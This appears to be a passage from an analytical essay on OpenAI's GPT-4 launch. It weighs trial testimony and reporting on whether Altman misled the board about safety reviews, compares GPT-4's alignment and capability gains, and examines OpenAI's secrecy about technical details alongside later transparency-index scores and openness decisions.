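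Hagey also reports that in winter 2022, Altman told the board that the joint safety committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, another board member, later learned that it had approved only one. If this account is right, the board was relying on false information about the safety process while OpenAI was preparing the launch. It doesn't establish that the other two enhancements were dangerous or that Altman knew he was wrong.

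Other witnesses made an innocent mistake seem less likely. Piedmont Exedra reported McCauley's testimony that the board "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman was sometimes deceptive with her and others, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*. Musk's lawyers also alleged that Altman had released a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. David Schizer, their expert on non-profit governance, said a board could not accept this, if true, even if the model turned out to be safe.

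Some of this evidence comes from people with reasons to think badly of Altman. Musk owned a competing AI company, and Campbell agreed under questioning that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than his. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) notes that Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei, whose memos about Altman were used by the New Yorker, both left OpenAI to found their own AI companies. Farrow and Marantz wrote that the documents contained no "smoking gun", only an accumulation of alleged deceptions. Still, the India episode concerns a specific review that did not happen, and Campbell's testimony matches Farrow and Marantz's account of it.

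On the stand, Altman rejected Musk's central claim that OpenAI and Microsoft had tried to "steal a charity". Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) quotes him as finding it difficult "to even wrap my head around that framing". His answer was about the company's structure, and Musk's case was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission, so no verdict could settle whether the safety review of GPT-4 was adequate.

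### Whether alignment improved faster than capability

Altman's standard was that alignment should improve faster than capability. On a crude comparison, GPT-4 met it in some respects. Its accuracy on MMLU rose to 86.4% from GPT-3.5's 70.0%, which means it made about 55% fewer errors. Its responses to forbidden requests fell by 82% and its toxic output by 89%, but its failures on the factuality tests fell by only about 36%, less than its errors on MMLU. These tests have no common scale, and Altman's standard requires separating alignment from capability, which he said is hard to do.

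Expected harm may be a more useful measure. It is roughly the chance that the model complies with a dangerous request multiplied by the damage its answer can do. If the chance falls by 82%, the damage per answer could grow more than fivefold before the total got worse. GPT-4 was probably well within that margin for casual misuse, given how poor its advice on weapons and hacking often was. But a determined attacker with a working jailbreak can make the model comply nearly every time, and then any increase in capability adds to the risk. OpenAI acknowledged that the pretrained model's abilities "remain latent" after fine-tuning, and that safety measures would have to become extremely reliable as models improved.

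OpenAI appeared to act on this in July 2023, when it announced a "superalignment" team and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told Farrow and Marantz, in reporting that Mowshowitz quotes, that the team received between 1% and 2%. The researchers believe OpenAI kept its better hardware for profitable work, which OpenAI disputes. OpenAI dissolved the team in 2024, before it had completed its mission.

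## OpenAI's decision to withhold technical details

OpenAI said in one sentence of the GPT-4 technical report that it would give no further details about the architecture, model size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction, training method "or similar". It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of models like GPT-4.

Architecture is the network's design, model size is its number of parameters (the values adjusted during training), and training compute is the total calculation used to train it. A competitor who knew these things, and what was in the data, could estimate the cost of building a similar model and copy the choices that had worked. OpenAI did say that GPT-4 was a Transformer, the type of network behind almost all large language models, and that it had learned from public and licensed data before RLHF, but little of this is particular to GPT-4.

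OpenAI withheld technical details even when reporting a successful prediction. It had predicted GPT-4's loss, a measure of how well the model predicts text, by fitting the curve L(C) = aCᵇ + c to the results of smaller models, where C is training compute and c is the loss that would remain however much compute was used. It published the formula and a graph but not the values of a, b or c, and it scaled the graph so that GPT-4's compute equals 1. The graph shows that the prediction was accurate, but readers can't work out how much compute GPT-4 took.

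Jakub Pachocki and Altman gave some information in interviews, but no numbers. Pachocki, then a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told Fortune's Kahn that the model's larger size and the larger amount of data seemed to be part of the reason it was more accurate. Altman told Fridman that the data came from open databases, partnerships and the internet.

### Four kinds of openness

In the argument that followed, people used "open" to mean several different things. OpenAI did some of them and not others:

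- Releasing the model itself, so that anyone can download its weights (another word for the parameters), run it and change it. OpenAI did not do this. People could use GPT-4 only through ChatGPT, the API and partners' products.
- Publishing how the model was made. OpenAI gave only the outline above.
- Giving technical details to auditors who keep them confidential. OpenAI promised some of this for later.
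- Publishing the model's known risks. OpenAI did this at length in the system card.

The promise to auditors is difficult to check. OpenAI wrote that it planned to share further technical details with "additional third parties", who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. It did not name them, set a date or say it would announce when it had shared the details, so it could have kept the promise privately. The outside testing it described does not show that it kept the promise, because testers such as ARC got access to the model and could learn how it behaved without learning how OpenAI had built it.

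The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a yearly study by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores AI companies on what they disclose. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored companies on whether any third party had direct access to a model's training data. OpenAI got no credit on that question for o3, a later model than GPT-4 and its flagship in May 2025. This doesn't show what OpenAI did with GPT-4, but it gives no sign that such access had become normal practice.

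### What Sutskever and Altman said

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, explained the decision to two journalists during launch week. He told Kahn the main reason was that "it is simply a competitive environment" and that OpenAI did not want rivals to reproduce its work quickly. He said safety would become a reason later, when models were capable enough to do serious harm.

In an interview with Vincent published by The Verge on 15 March, *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, Sutskever said that GPT-4 had taken nearly everyone at OpenAI a very long time to produce, and that many companies wanted to do the same thing. He said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side" for withholding technical details. When Vincent asked why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research, Sutskever answered, "Flat out, we were wrong."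 He expected that in a few years it would be "completely obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI is just not wise".

OpenAI's technical report presented competition and safety as equal reasons for withholding GPT-4's details in March 2023. According to Sutskever, the company withheld them mostly to protect its lead.

Altman gave neither reason when he discussed the subject with Fridman. According to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Fridman praised OpenAI for publishing its safety concerns but told Altman that "you could be more open". Altman asked him whether OpenAI should open source GPT-4. Fridman said no, because he knew people at OpenAI and thought they were good, and Altman asked what that had to do with it. Altman then said that GPT-4 was "closed in some sense, but we give more access to it", and that Google would probably not have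 offered an API at all. "Maybe we didn't go as open as people wanted," he said, but OpenAI had distributed the model "pretty broadly".

OpenAI had distributed GPT-4 broadly, but that is different from any of the four kinds of openness. Someone could use GPT-4 every day and learn nothing about its size or its data. Earlier in the conversation, Altman had told Fridman that OpenAI did not have to "out-compete everyone", because he expected many AGIs and thought it would be good to have several from different makers. This is slightly at odds with Sutskever's main reason for secrecy, although a company can welcome competitors and still not want to help them.

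### The safety argument

Sutskever only sketched the safety argument. In full, it needs three premises:

1. Publishing the details would help other developers build a model like GPT-4 sooner.
2. Earlier copies would do harm, either by speeding up a race between companies or by giving more people a model to misuse.
3. This harm would be greater than the loss to science and safety research from keeping the details secret.

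The first premise is the easiest to accept, since OpenAI would have had no competitive reason to hide details that were useless to competitors. But some details are more useful than others. A training method could save a competitor months of experiments, while a list of the languages in the data would save it very little.

It is also unclear how long secrecy delays other developers. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives two estimates, its own and one by the research group Epoch AI, and both put the best open models about four months behind the best closed ones. The gap might have been shorter if the closed developers had published more. Even so, the estimates suggest a delay of months, which is useful to a company but may not give society enough time to prepare for much.

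The second premise combines two harms, a race between companies and misuse. OpenAI's fear of a race applies to technical details, since the companies that could afford to use them were the ones that would be racing. Misuse depends much more on the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights can train out the safety measures and run the model without supervision, whereas someone with only a description still has to pay for chips, collect data and do the training.

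Sutskever did not distinguish between sharing research and releasing a model. When Vincent asked him about sharing research, he answered that open-sourcing powerful AI was a bad idea. That is a reasonable argument against releasing GPT-4's weights, but a much weaker one for hiding the number of parameters. Secrecy at OpenAI could delay the misuse of models as good as GPT-4, but not of weaker ones that were already available. As Vincent noted, Meta's language model LLaMA had leaked online a few weeks before. Altman told Fridman it was a certainty that there would soon be many capable open source models with few or no safety controls.

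Most of the researchers who objected disputed the third premise. Ben Schmidt, a vice president at Nomic AI, tweeted that OpenAI was disclosing "nothing" about the contents of its training set. That was a slight exaggeration, since OpenAI reported that it had included part of GSM-8K, a set of school maths problems, and had accidentally mixed in portions of BIG-bench, a public collection of tests whose results it then left out. But it disclosed these details because they affected test scores, and they describe a tiny part of the data.

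Schmidt told Vincent that people needed to know what assumptions had gone into the model to judge where it would fail. He said he wouldn't trust a self-driving car that had trained without any experience of snow. William Falcon, chief executive of Lightning AI, asked how ethical researchers were supposed to suggest solutions when the model went wrong.

OpenAI did not explain why GPT-4 became less well calibrated during post-training. Because it withheld the training data and method, outside researchers could not look for the cause by repeating the training with one part changed. With only API access, they could do little more than confirm that the problem existed. OpenAI also said it had scored the exams with and without the questions that the model had seen in training and reported the lower score, but nobody outside the company could search the training data to check.

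Sutskever agreed that there was "merit" in the idea that wider study helps develop safeguards. He answered that OpenAI gave certain academic and research institutions access to its systems. This meets part of the objection, because finding faults is valuable even when their cause stays unknown.

### The case for withholding

Some people outside OpenAI accepted the decision, at least in part. Falcon said the company had "every right" to make it, though he thought it set a bad precedent. Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Vincent that OpenAI's reasons were good.

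The best argument for OpenAI's decision is probably that publication is irreversible. OpenAI could withhold the details of GPT-4 and release them a few years later if they turned out to be harmless, but it could not take back published details that turned out to be dangerous. In March 2023 nobody knew how capable the same methods would make later models. A company that expects to need secrecy for a later model may also want to start early, since much of what it would publish about one model would help people build the next.

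But waiting would make GPT-4's details less useful to researchers, who needed them most while it was the leading model and a huge number of people were starting to depend on it. The argument also supports secrecy about almost any detail of almost any model, so it needs some limit. OpenAI could have described the languages, dates and broad kinds of text in GPT-4's training data, which would have answered much of Schmidt's complaint without revealing the method.

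Whittlestone mainly argued that individual companies should not be making these decisions. She wanted agreed practices, with independent third parties playing a greater role in judging the risks and whether a release made sense. She was probably right, because OpenAI was weighing what the public would lose through secrecy against the risks of disclosure to the public, and secrecy also protected its own business.

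### Copyright and the founding promise

Two other objections concern OpenAI's motives and would stand even if the safety argument were sound.

OpenAI may have withheld its training data for legal reasons. Developers collect much of their text from the web, and a lot of it is under copyright. By March 2023, artists and the photo agency Getty Images were already suing companies that made image generators. Vincent asked Sutskever whether this was a reason for the secrecy. Sutskever replied that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason it withheld the number of parameters. He did not reply when asked if OpenAI could say definitively that the data contained no pirated material.

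His silence proves little, because a company that might be sued has reason not to answer, whatever the truth is. Wan and colleagues write that copyright cases discourage developers from disclosing their data, and they note that Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion.

Elon Musk's complaint was about the promises OpenAI made in 2015, when its founders, including Musk, Altman and Sutskever, said it would "freely collaborate" with others and create value for everyone rather than for shareholders. *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open* (Mollman, 2023) quotes a February 2023 tweet in which Musk said he had named the company "Open" AI because it was meant to be open source, but that it had become a "closed source, maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft". Walid Magdy of the Alan Turing Institute in London suggested renaming it ClosedAI.

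This objection weakens the competitive reason most. OpenAI said in its founding statement that freedom from financial obligations would let it concentrate on benefiting people, but by 2023 it was keeping secrets to stay ahead of other companies. Altman said OpenAI changed its structure because it had tried and failed to raise enough money as a non-profit. That may well be true, and an organisation can fairly drop a promise that it comes to think is dangerous, as Sutskever said OpenAI had, but neither point makes commercial secrecy a safety measure.

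Some critics had commercial interests of their own. Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI competed with OpenAI, used the row to offer jobs to OpenAI's staff. Musk later sued OpenAI over its change of direction, but his own AI company, xAI, tied for last place in the 2025 transparency index, with 14 points out of 100.

### OpenAI's position since 2023

Sutskever's prediction that everyone would soon reject open-sourcing has not come true, even at OpenAI. On 31 January 2025, shortly after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a strong open model, Altman was asked on Reddit whether he would consider publishing OpenAI's research. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025) reports that he was in favour, and takes its headline from his comment on the company's record on openness. In the longer quotation in Kowatek's *Sam Altman* (2025), he says that this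 is his own view, that not everyone at OpenAI agrees, and that a new open source strategy is "not our current highest priority".

That August, OpenAI released two models called gpt-oss, its first with downloadable weights since GPT-2 in 2019. Fortune (2025) quotes Altman's hope that they would "enable new kinds of research". *The Re-Opening of OpenAI* gives the larger model's size as 117 billion parameters and describes its architecture. OpenAI had refused to publish either detail about GPT-4, but it could hardly have kept them secret for gpt-oss, since anyone who downloads a model can count its parameters.

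Open weights alone don't include the source code, training data and methods that come with a fully open source model, as Reuters' *OpenAI plans to release open-weight language model in coming months* explains. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none gave the full account of its data that the usual definition of open source AI requires. Schmidt's question about what a model has learned from can therefore go unanswered even when anyone can download the model.

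OpenAI has remained secretive about its leading models. The transparency index gives it these scores for o3, as a share of the available points:

| Subject | OpenAI | Average of 13 companies |
|---|---|---|
| How it acquired the data | 8% | 31% |
| Size and makeup of the data | 0% | 15% |
| Training compute | 0% | 26% |
| Basic facts about the model, such as size | 0% | 38% |
| Risks | 60% | 32% |
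| Measures against those risks | 80% | 37% |

OpenAI discloses more than most companies about what could go wrong with a model and almost nothing about how it makes one, much as it did with GPT-4. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave OpenAI a total score 14 points lower than in 2024, but it explains that the questions had changed and several had become stricter, so the drop may not mean that OpenAI had become more secretive. OpenAI's rank is easier to interpret. Among the six companies in all three editions, it fell from second in 2023 to fifth in 2025.

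IBM scored 95, which shows that a company can publish nearly all of this and stay in business. But this is weaker evidence about OpenAI. IBM put the total cost of one of its Granite models at about $10 million, and the details of a small model help competitors less and contribute less to the development of dangerous capabilities.

The European Union has since made some disclosure compulsory. Its AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to publish a summary of the content they used for training. This has applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market have until August 2027. The summary must cover the main sources, partly so that copyright holders can enforce their rights, but it can be general enough to protect trade secrets. Developers do not have to publish a model's size or training compute, but they must record both and give them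 to regulators on request, which is close to what Whittlestone had asked for in 2023.
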